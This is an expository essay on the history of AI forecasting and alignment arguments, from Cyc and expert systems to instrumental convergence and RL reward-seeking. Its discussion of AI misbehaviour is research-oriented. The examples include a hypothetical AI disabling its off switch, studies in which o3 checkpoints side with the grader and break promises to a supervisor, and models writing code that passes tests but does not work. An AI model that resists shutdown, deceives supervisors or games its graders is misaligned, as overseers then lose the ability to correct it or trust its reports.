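Expert systems also had problems because they lacked everyday knowledge. John McCarthy pointed out that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would already have died of dehydration. MYCIN had no rule about this because its builders hadn't designed it for cholera.

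Researchers called expert systems brittle. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes McCarthy's explanation that such programs are hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually do not recognize their own limitations". A human specialist faced with a problem outside their specialty can fall back on more general knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of a factory where somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realize that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through the hole. A scheduling program that represents the machine only as "available" or "unavailable" can't work this out.

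Adding a rule about holes would fix this one case, but the builders would have to think of every such case beforehand. Dreyfus's objection about horse races was similar. Lenat's answer was to write down the general knowledge itself.

### Cyc

Lenat began the Cyc project at MCC in 1984. The team planned to take a one-volume encyclopedia and write down, in a formal language, both the contents of its articles and the background knowledge needed to understand them. One of the team's examples was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader understands that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. A program needs to be told that people react only to events they know about, that they must be alive to do so, and that news about famous people travels.

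The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. Lenat and colleagues assumed that each person could enter one paragraph a day, and estimated the total at about 150 person-years. By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum were aiming for just under a million frames. (A frame is a record of one concept, with labelled slots for its properties.) They arrived at this number in several ways:

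1. The encyclopedia would need 30,000 articles × 30 frames = 900,000 frames.
2. Marvin Minsky suggested that a person adds four entries an hour to long-term memory. Over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21, that makes 800,000.
3. A Japanese dictionary project estimated 200,000 words, with one frame per word, for each of a few languages.

The agreement looks reassuring, but each estimate depends on a guess about what counts as one item of knowledge.

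Writing the frames was only the first stage. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that after about a decade, the program would know enough to learn faster by reading than people could teach it by hand. After another decade or so it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge, and it could then go beyond what people knew by doing its own research. Thirty-six years later Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, described what the project had achieved:

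| | Expected in 1987 | Reported in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 years for the hand-written stage | Four decades |
| Work | About 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Size | Under a million frames | Tens of millions of hand-written assertions |
| Way of adding knowledge | Mostly reading, after the first decade | People still checked each general rule by hand |

The sizes aren't directly comparable, because one frame can hold many assertions. But the project had taken about four times as long and ten times as much labour as planned, and the program still hadn't reached the stage where it could learn mostly on its own.

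The team found ways to make each entry cover many cases. For instance, they gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. Cyc could then infer that a moose is not a mouse without needing a separate rule for each pair of species, which would have meant about a hundred million rules for 10,000 common types of living things.

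Reasoning was harder than the 1987 paper had suggested. Cyc's formal language could express almost anything people say, but a general method for drawing conclusions from it was extremely slow. The team eventually added more than 1,100 specialized reasoning modules, such as one that solves quadratic equations. Lenat noticed that over a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached the general method, so his team quietly turned it off about ten years before the 2023 paper.

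This counts against "Knowledge is All There Is", at least in its simplest form. Lenat and Feigenbaum could reply that the modules are knowledge too, since the team often created them by asking experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning. But if every successful method of reasoning counts as knowledge, it is hard to see what could refute the hypothesis.

### Which part of the claim lasted

The Cyc plan relied on the assumption that people would have to write the first large body of knowledge by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a program that knows very little can't learn much quickly. They had seen this in Lenat's own learning programs, which made some discoveries and then stopped finding new ones. They put the alternative, "If only our neural net were big enough," on a list of wishful thoughts.

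There was already some evidence against this assumption. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM began to build a speech recognizer without writing down what words mean. The recognizer relied on calculations of how likely one word is to follow another, made from text that included 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust cases. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Computers soon became much faster, and by about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in most language-processing research.

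Language models later acquired far more general knowledge in a similar way, by learning to predict text. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues accept in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that these models do very well on tasks that require knowledge about the world. So the belief that a capable system must know a great deal has outlasted expert systems, but people expected to have to write most of that knowledge down because of the technology they had at the time.

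Chaudhri and colleagues still want a large collection of knowledge that people can read and verify, because a language model's knowledge is mostly implicit and comes with no formal guarantees. Lenat and Marcus make a related argument, based partly on mistakes by the chatbots of 2023, such as ChatGPT's answer that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. Better models can avoid mistakes like that. Lenat and Marcus's more lasting point is that Cyc can list every step of an argument and the source of each fact it used, while a language model's answer doesn't come with such a record even when it is correct.

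### Tacit skill, Brooks and Moravec

Some knowledge is hard to write down because the people who have it can't put it into words. Even in fields where expert systems succeeded, specialists usually had no complete list of rules to give. Builders would write a first version, show the specialist its mistakes and add the corrections. This method depends on the specialist being able to say what went wrong, so it works less well for riding a bicycle or recognizing a face. Lenat and Marcus concede that it may not be possible to express in English what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

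Two roboticists saw this as a sign of a deeper mistake. Rodney Brooks (1988), in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, wrote that expert systems were only mildly successful because their picture of the world was too simple, and that broadening it had been "frustratingly difficult". He doubted that there was a single key to intelligence and described it as "a vast, complex collection of simpler processes". Earlier robots such as Shakey had built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then tried to follow the plan. Brooks pointed to insects, which move well with tiny brains, and built robots that responded directly to what they sensed. A company he co-founded had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s.

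In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find the older skills easy because they use them mostly without awareness, which is also why they can't describe them to a programmer.

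Moravec's observation fits MYCIN well, since the program started only after people had examined the patient. His explanation works better for hand-written programs than for machines that learn. Given enough examples, a machine may learn a skill that people can't describe. Neural networks became good at sorting photographs in 2012, years before they could write a decent essay, even though vision evolved very long ago.

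Language models also count against the stronger view that a machine must master perception and movement before it can deal with abstract subjects. They are consistent with Brooks's more modest claim that intelligence has many parts, because a trained network could contain many different processes.

In a 1988 column, Brooks was sceptical of neural networks, which were becoming fashionable again. He wrote that they had rarely done anything outside a computer simulation, which was a reasonable description at the time. He also mocked Bernard Widrow, a Stanford professor who he said had predicted in 1962 that people would soon talk to neural networks in English instead of programming. When Brooks republished the column 37 years later, he looked up Widrow's paper and admitted that he had exaggerated what it said. Widrow had described a future computer that people would teach with examples, in "the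 language of men".

### The risks that seemed urgent

The obvious danger of programs like these was bad advice. A brittle system can be right for months and then give a confident answer to a case it wasn't designed for, when its user may have stopped checking. It was also unclear whether the doctor, the hospital, the programmers or the specialist who supplied the faulty rule would be legally responsible if a patient died. Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications among the questions they hadn't answered. With an expert system, a court could at least find out which rule had caused the error. That is much harder with a neural network, so this risk has outlasted expert systems and in one respect has become worse.

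People also worried about lost skills. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus warned in 1986 that trainees who learned from expert systems might never get beyond the level of the rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum were more hopeful, and thought written rules could train people faster than an apprenticeship. The Dreyfus brothers' worry was particularly serious because expert systems themselves depended on the skills that might be lost. MYCIN's builders kept it up to date with the experience of practising specialists, and if fewer doctors had become specialists, there would eventually have been nobody to correct the rules.

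The most frightening possibility was that computers would make military decisions. In 1983 the US military research agency DARPA started a programme that included expert systems to advise pilots and naval commanders. The same year President Reagan proposed a missile defence, nicknamed "Star Wars", in which computers would have had only minutes to respond to an attack. The software engineer David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project in 1985. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, so nobody could trust it to work the first time. He didn't think expert systems would help, because adding a new rule after each failure makes a program's behaviour hard to predict. Geoffrey Hinton, later a leading figure in deep learning, left the United States for Toronto partly because he opposed American computer scientists working on "Star Wars".

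Parnas's argument about testing applies to any system that has to work in a situation its builders can't reproduce beforehand, whether or not the system uses rules.

### What the enthusiasm was about

Most of the evidence suggests that researchers in the 1980s did not share the earlier belief that human-level AI was close. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement was about narrow commercial tools. In 1984 *Fortune* called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but predicted that few would outperform human experts. Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, told the magazine that the systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

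Senior researchers also warned about the excitement while it was still growing. Drew McDermott, who moderated a panel in 1984, said that colleagues with more than about four years in the field felt a "deep unease" that high expectations would end in disaster. He urged them to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. The winter came anyway, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Many expert systems survived under another name, as companies in the 1990s began to call the same kind of rule-based automation "business logic".

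Muehlhauser knows of only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three were based on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems. Moravec, for example, estimated how many calculations the brain performs per second and worked out when a computer could match it. This method doesn't depend on any particular kind of program, but it assumes somebody will have a suitable one by the time the hardware is ready.

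Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan is arguably a fourth forecast, about knowledge rather than hardware. They were less confident about the schedule than about anything else in their paper, and said only that there was "suggestive evidence" that the work could be finished before 2000. Lenat seems to have regarded Cyc as a gamble. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as asking how many people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". He thought anyone who got such a chance should take it.

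## What did the first alignment arguments assume, and did language models refute them?

Lenat's team thought people would have to write down a machine's knowledge by hand. In the 2000s a few writers on AI risk worried about writing down a machine's goals, because a very capable machine might pursue a badly written goal with disastrous results. The best known were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose paper "The Basic AI Drives" came out in 2008; and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Wiener had already warned about giving machines the wrong purposes, and Good had described an intelligence explosion.

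Early writers on alignment could learn little from the machines of their time, so they relied mainly on the theory of rational choice. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by the law professor Peter Salib and a co-author, points out that the most advanced machine learning then did things like rank search results.

### The argument in steps

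None of the three set the argument out in exactly this form, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. A very advanced AI will act as an agent that maximises expected utility.
2. Its goal will be whatever its designers specified, even if they meant something else. Greater intelligence won't correct the goal.
3. Most possible goals conflict with human survival if a powerful enough agent pursues them fully.
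4. Most goals also favour gaining power, because resources, survival and greater intelligence help with nearly anything.
5. The AI may rewrite its own code until it is far more capable than people, who then can't stop it.
6. So unless the designers get the goal almost exactly right, the likely outcome is catastrophe.

The second half of step 2 depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. Step 4 is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

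An agent that maximises expected utility gives each possible outcome a number, U, for how well it meets the goal. It then averages over the outcomes an action might have, weighting each by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose an AI runs a factory and U is the number of paperclips it makes. If it starts making paperclips right away, there is a 90 percent chance that it makes a million and a 10 percent chance that the owner switches it off halfway, at 500,000. The expected utility is 950,000. If it first takes time to disable the off switch, it will certainly make 990,000. So it disables the switch, although nobody gave it a goal of staying on. A penalty of 100,000 for touching the switch would change its choice, but only if the designers thought to add one.

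A more modest goal may not help. In one version of Bostrom's best-known example, which AI Frontiers retells, the AI's goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them and then keeps recounting them, because it can never be certain of the total. Each recount slightly raises the expected utility, so the AI eventually turns the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

Omohundro's reason for expecting step 1 was that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up back at the start with less money. He argued that an AI able to change its own code would remove such inconsistencies. But an AI can be consistent without having an ambitious goal. A program that answers each question as well as it can and then stops is consistent, and it has no use for more resources.

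Several of the steps are stronger than the argument needs:

| Step | What the early writers often assumed | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximising | A single agent with one fixed utility function | An AI that competently pursues some goal over a long period |
| 2. The goal | People write the goal by hand | The goal the AI ends up with can differ from the intended one |
| 3. Conflict with survival | Goals are like random draws from all possible goals | The goals that training tends to produce conflict with people's interests |
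| 4. Power | Nothing in the goal counts against taking power | Power helps enough to be worth its costs and risks |
| 5. Loss of control | One AI rewrites its own code and gets far ahead | People can't reliably stop the AI, or a group of AIs |

The assumption about hand-written goals clearly came from the technology, since people had programmed symbolic AI by writing things down. Self-rewriting code was also easier to picture when a program consisted of readable instructions. Step 4 depends much less on technology, because it applies to anything that pursues a goal competently.

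The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on technology, but it supports less than people sometimes claim. It implies that a brilliant machine *could* have making paperclips as its only goal. Step 3 also requires an assumption about how likely such goals are. According to AI Frontiers, the classic arguments treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with people's survival. The thesis doesn't justify that assumption, and if developers influence which goals a machine ends up with, they shouldn't expect all possible goals to be equally likely.

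### The power-seeking theorem

Some researchers thought that people worried about machines seeking power because they imagined machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a proof that doesn't mention human instincts. They used Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite list of states, a list of actions, and a probability for each state an action might lead to. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward in the long run.

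For example, suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. One leads to a permanent "off" state, and the other leads to a hall with nine rooms, any of which the robot can settle in. If we assign any ten different rewards to these ten final states in every possible order, the highest reward is in one of the nine rooms in 90 percent of the assignments. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would therefore enter the hall in 90 percent of them. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

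They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with rewards t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over a range of reward functions, and the first factor puts the answer on the same scale as a single reward. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2. The hall has a power of 9/10, because the highest of nine such numbers is 9/10 on average.

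The theorem applies to any agent and environment that meet its conditions, whatever the agent is made of, but the conditions are demanding. The agent must act optimally, which no trained system does outside very simple problems. The environment must also have the right symmetry, so that the options behind one door include a copy of those behind the other. "Most" here means most of the shuffled reward functions, including those no developer would ever use, and a developer can choose one of the 10 percent that make switching off optimal. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when AI systems might start to seek power on a large scale, and left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for later work.

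### Gallow's criticism

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks whether catastrophe would be likely if goals really were random. He imagines Sia, a perfectly rational superintelligence, and gives each way the world could turn out a number for how much she wants it. For an observer who knows nothing about her, these numbers are independent of one another, have the same average and are equally likely to fall above or below it.

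If Sia has only two options, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if one is "acquire more resources", because for any set of desires that favours resources, there is a mirror-image set that counts against them. With more options or several stages, Gallow finds three biases:

1. **Leaving less to chance.** An act with many possible results averages good and bad worlds, so its expected utility is usually middling. A more predictable act is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of his illustrations, Sia chooses the most predictable of three acts about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable about 29 percent.
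2. **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can choose freely between prizes *a* and *b*, or change her desires so that she will certainly choose *a*. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two worlds, while changing them gives her only one. If all three worlds are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.
3. **Having more choices later.** If Sia can take today's prize or wait for four others, today's prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits.

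The third bias, towards options that leave more choices for later, closely resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow points out that it isn't a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. The bias makes her more likely to pull the trigger.

He also points out that more money or intelligence could be useful to Sia without being rational for her to pursue, a distinction people often miss. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because trying would take a long time and probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, building advanced technology first would slow her down.

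Even the bias towards keeping desires is controversial. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. This seems right about an agent's consistency at each moment. But an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist next year can predict that there will be fewer if it stops wanting them, so while it still has that goal, it has a reason to keep it.

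Gallow's model has a weakness too. Sia's desires about different worlds are independent, so we can't infer from her love of a world with a million paperclips how she feels about one with a million and one. In goals that people would recognise as goals, such desires are related. Someone who wants more of something usually wants more still, and this makes resources valuable in many situations. A random draw from recognisable goals would therefore probably produce more resource-seeking than Gallow finds. But he is right that random desires alone don't show that catastrophe is "the default outcome", as Bostrom put it. Gallow concludes that researchers need to find out what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

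### Machines that know what people mean

In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, and the building explodes and throws her out. It is hard to add enough conditions to the wish to rule out every bad result, as with the robot that tidied a room by throwing everything out of the window.

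Language models can now easily answer whether the son would be happy with the explosion. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this ability counts against part of the original case. He said that GPT-4, a leading model of the time, could judge everyday outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, so people had a usable description of human values inside a computer without having written it by hand. He thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected this to be much harder.

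They replied that they had never doubted that an intelligent machine would understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care. Bostrom's book is good evidence for this, because he wrote there that an AI might understand what its programmers had meant and still pursue the goal they had given it. Barnett answered that he was making a narrower claim, that people now had something they could consult or use as a target in training, not that machines had turned out to understand values.

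Barnett seems right on that narrower claim, because a language model learns what people mean during pretraining, before developers shape most of its behaviour. Developers can therefore refer to concepts the model already has. Bostrom pictured a machine whose developers must set its goal before it is clever enough to understand a vague instruction, because it may resist any change afterwards. The old arguments assumed this order because nobody had a machine that could understand ordinary language before it was given a task.

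However, a good judge of outcomes is not enough on its own. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but looks excellent to the judge. Someone who picks the best-looking of 10 plans will almost never encounter one. A system that searches through a million plans will find about a hundred, and may well rank them at the top. The harder a system searches for a high score, the better the judge has to be, whether the judge is a person or a language model.

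A model also doesn't always act on what it can explain. Yudkowsky (2026) writes in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that the part of an AI that talks to users and apologises for its mistakes doesn't seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the part that talks to Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who reassured the Soviet government, probably sincerely, and learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. The comparison is based largely on Yudkowsky's own experience with the models of August 2026. It is also imperfect, because one network produces both the talk and the code, while an ambassador and his government are separate people. But he is right that friendly conversation is weak evidence of how a model behaves on a long task.

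### Imitation and its limits

In AI Frontiers, Salib and his co-author go further than Barnett. They argue that if a machine becomes intelligent mainly by imitating people, its goals will probably be roughly human too. In that case step 3 fails, because the goals aren't random draws. They also argue that language models have become excellent at reasoning without turning into maximisers of any kind, and they find it hard to imagine one counting a user's paperclips over and over.

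The first point is strong because it gives a reason to expect some goals rather than others. The second is weaker, because a chatbot that answers a question and stops has little opportunity to recount anything, so its moderation may come from its task. Imitation also copies bad behaviour as well as good. AI Frontiers accepts this, and notes that people are a catastrophic risk to one another despite having human goals, partly because they compete for scarce resources. Salib and his co-author would respond to the same risk from AI with legal institutions, starting with rights for capable AI systems to hold property and make contracts.

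Salib also doubts step 5. An AI that builds a more powerful successor can't guarantee that the successor will share its goals, which is the same problem its human developers face. A cautious AI might therefore decide not to build one. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will improve itself, but it applies less to an AI that has solved the alignment problem for its own successors or doesn't mind being replaced.

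Thane Ruthenis, another writer on alignment, rejected this whole kind of evidence in 2023. He argued that existing AI systems say almost nothing about the dangerous ones, because both get the name "AI" but may work quite differently inside. What matters, in his view, is how powerful general intelligences behave, and people are the only examples so far. People plan, pursue goals across very different situations, and sometimes do terrible things to those who are weaker. (Steven Byrnes similarly expects the dangerous AI to be of a different kind.)

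Ruthenis has found a real gap in the optimists' reasoning. "Language models are mild, so advanced AI will be mild" follows the three-step pattern again, leaving out the premise that advanced AI will work like today's language models. But his own argument needs a similar premise, that advanced AI will resemble people in the ways that make people dangerous. His critics answered that one could just as well generalise from the fact that most people care about others and don't try to destroy the world. They also pointed out that language models might themselves become very powerful by reasoning in text over many steps, which would make the evidence from them directly relevant.

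"Nearly no data" was an overstatement even in 2023, since experiments on existing models can at least show how training changes behaviour. Ruthenis accepted that they provide some evidence about this. His position also makes it hard to say what evidence from present systems could count against the classic argument, which leads to the charge that it is unfalsifiable.

### What reinforcement learning changes

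AI Frontiers ends with a warning from Salib and his co-author that models' goals might drift away from human ones as the models spend more of their training on earning rewards. Researchers have since been able to test this prediction. Newer models also go through reinforcement learning on difficult problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, learned in much the same way and developed strategies that people found alien.

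One way this could happen is for a model to start pursuing the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please the grader behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

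1. They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In a second set, the preferences are the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set, so that the two copies had opposite beliefs about the grader.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the styles they used.

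The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate an example. If both copies wrote in the style they believed the grader preferred, they were siding with the grader against the users. An earlier version of the test failed because it described only one party's preference, and the models guessed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

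Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models, each trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then used it on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and EU law, the model's preferences changed little during the run.

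A more worrying test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had explicitly promised something to a supervisor but had to break the promise to complete its task. The documents gave the grader one preference and OpenAI's leadership the opposite one. The model broke its promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
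|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the same 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make it less honest. Documents could make it far more honest if they led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes acknowledged the conflict with its developers' wishes. This is fairly direct evidence for the defenders' old distinction, because the model understood what its developers wanted and did something else.

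Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

These results partly support the warning from Salib and his co-author. The late version of o3 had drifted from what people normally expect of an honest assistant towards doing whatever earns a reward. But "do what the grader rewards" is a predictable product of training, not a random draw from the space of all goals, and the experiment didn't test whether such a model would try to gain power. The versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues worry most about situations where nobody is grading, since a model that has learned to follow the grader then has nothing to keep it to its developers'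 intentions.

The effect may not be general, either. In a solo course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It may have had too little reinforcement learning for the tendency to appear, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

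Researchers have begun to work out mathematically when to expect such a tendency. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, for a trait that some of a model's answers have and others lack, it says:

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

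Suppose that 20 percent of a model's attempts involve thinking about the grader, and that these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share rises to 27 percent after one round, 36 percent after two and about 94 percent after ten. Real training adjusts weights instead of copying attempts, so this is only an approximation. A trait can spread this way without causing the higher reward. If careful answers earn more and are also longer, long answers will become more common even though nobody rewarded length.

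Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a framework of this kind, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

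For example, suppose each round of training doubles the odds of a trick that works only on that round's type of task, and multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by 1.5 whatever the task. After ten rounds on one type of task, the trick's odds have grown about 1,000-fold and the grader strategy's only about 58-fold. But if the ten rounds cover ten different types of task, each trick's odds only double, while the grader strategy's still grow about 58-fold.

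Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by training it on a wider range of examples. That works if the wrong lesson eventually leads to a low score. But a model that works out what each grader rewards will keep scoring well, however many new tasks the developers add.

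## What has deep learning led people to expect?

AI safety researchers were already worried about rewards in 2016, when the most impressive deep networks played games. DeepMind, a London laboratory, had trained a network to play old video games from the pixels on the screen. That March its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Within about five years, language models had replaced game-playing programs as most people's idea of advanced AI, and expectations had changed as a result.

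### When the typical AI played games

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that debates about superintelligence had become too speculative. They chose five problems that researchers could already study in experiments, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Most of the problems have a counterpart in language models, though some became easier:

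| Problem | The cleaning robot | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Knows that people value vases, but may delete a file that is in its way |
| Reward hacking | Closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | Writes code that passes the tests but doesn't work |
| Oversight | Throws out somebody's phone, because nobody can check every item | Writes answers that are too technical for the people rating them |
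| Exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Takes no actions during pretraining, but can do damage when it learns by acting |
| New surroundings | Uses its office habits in a factory | Gets requests unlike any in its training |

Amodei and colleagues cited some real cases of reward hacking. Reinforcement learners had found glitches that let them win video games. In another case, a program that evolved circuits was supposed to produce one that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

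"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers several remedies, and their flaws show how little knowledge of ordinary life was built into machines in 2016. Penalising the robot for each kind of damage would again require an endless list of rules. A penalty for any change to the room would make the robot stop people from changing things too. The designer might instead penalise only differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous if the robot is holding something heavy. Limiting the robot's influence is also hard to express mathematically. By one standard measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot has only two options, pressing it or not.

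Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a designer really wants the robot to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Nobody at the time could give a machine that much common sense. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into small grid worlds, in which the reward sometimes left out part of what the designers wanted. As the researchers expected, standard reinforcement learners did badly on those tests because they could not learn about anything the reward left out.

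### From game players to language models

Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, recalled in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025) that ten years earlier people had expected agents to come from opaque networks, which people could supervise only by watching what they did. He said it had been "very far from clear" that agents would instead come from models trained on language.

A language model is first trained to imitate human writing, and this changed what people worried about. The model can imitate a careful doctor, a swindler or the villain of a novel, so researchers began to ask which persona (the character a model presents) training produces and how easily a user can change it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had dealt only with accidents, but misuse became a much bigger concern. Unlike a Go program, a model that has learned from a large part of the internet might help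 someone write malicious software or make a weapon.

Researchers paid less attention to exploration for a while, since a model can learn from existing text without trying anything dangerous. Reward hacking remained a problem because developers still used rewards after pretraining. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it partly to unreliable human feedback and partly to poor reward models, networks that learn to predict what people will approve of. The tests on OpenAI's o3 show that reward hacking was still a problem in 2026.

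Amodei and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning and similar systems to be concrete, but thought other kinds of AI would probably have similar problems. They were right about reward hacking, which can occur wherever developers train a capable system on an imperfect score. Their emphasis on physical accidents and dangerous experiments depended more on the machines of 2016.

### Scaling laws

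Language models also gave people a new reason to expect steady progress. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion weights, and measured each model's loss, meaning its average penalty for bad predictions. When the models had plenty of data and training, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

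N is the number of weights, excluding those that only represent the vocabulary and the positions of words, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. For 1.5 billion weights, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, so the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of 10 percent. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, which lowers it to 2.19 and raises the typical probability to 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights.

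Computation follows a similar law with an exponent of about 0.050, so halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much computation. The returns are poor but predictable, so a company could estimate how well a huge model would predict text before paying to train it.

The formula doesn't predict which abilities come with a lower loss, so people had to guess, and some guessed well. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a 2019 blog post by Scott Alexander about GPT-2, an early language model that couldn't count past five without mistakes. Alexander thought GPT-2 would fail to add 4,008 and 2,006, but that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would succeed. Later models do such sums easily. He was extrapolating from what GPT-2 had picked up from text without being taught, which was better evidence than the US Navy had from the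 perceptron in 1958. But much of the more recent progress in mathematics came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, which the 2020 formula doesn't cover.

The formula's numbers also depend on the technology. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text piece by piece and keeps a running summary. The LSTMs predicted the first part of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later parts. Their results therefore followed a different curve, and a forecaster who could measure only LSTMs would have expected less from larger models. The layout of a transformer mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The constant N_c also depends on how the text is divided into pieces, so Kaplan and colleagues say it has no fundamental meaning.

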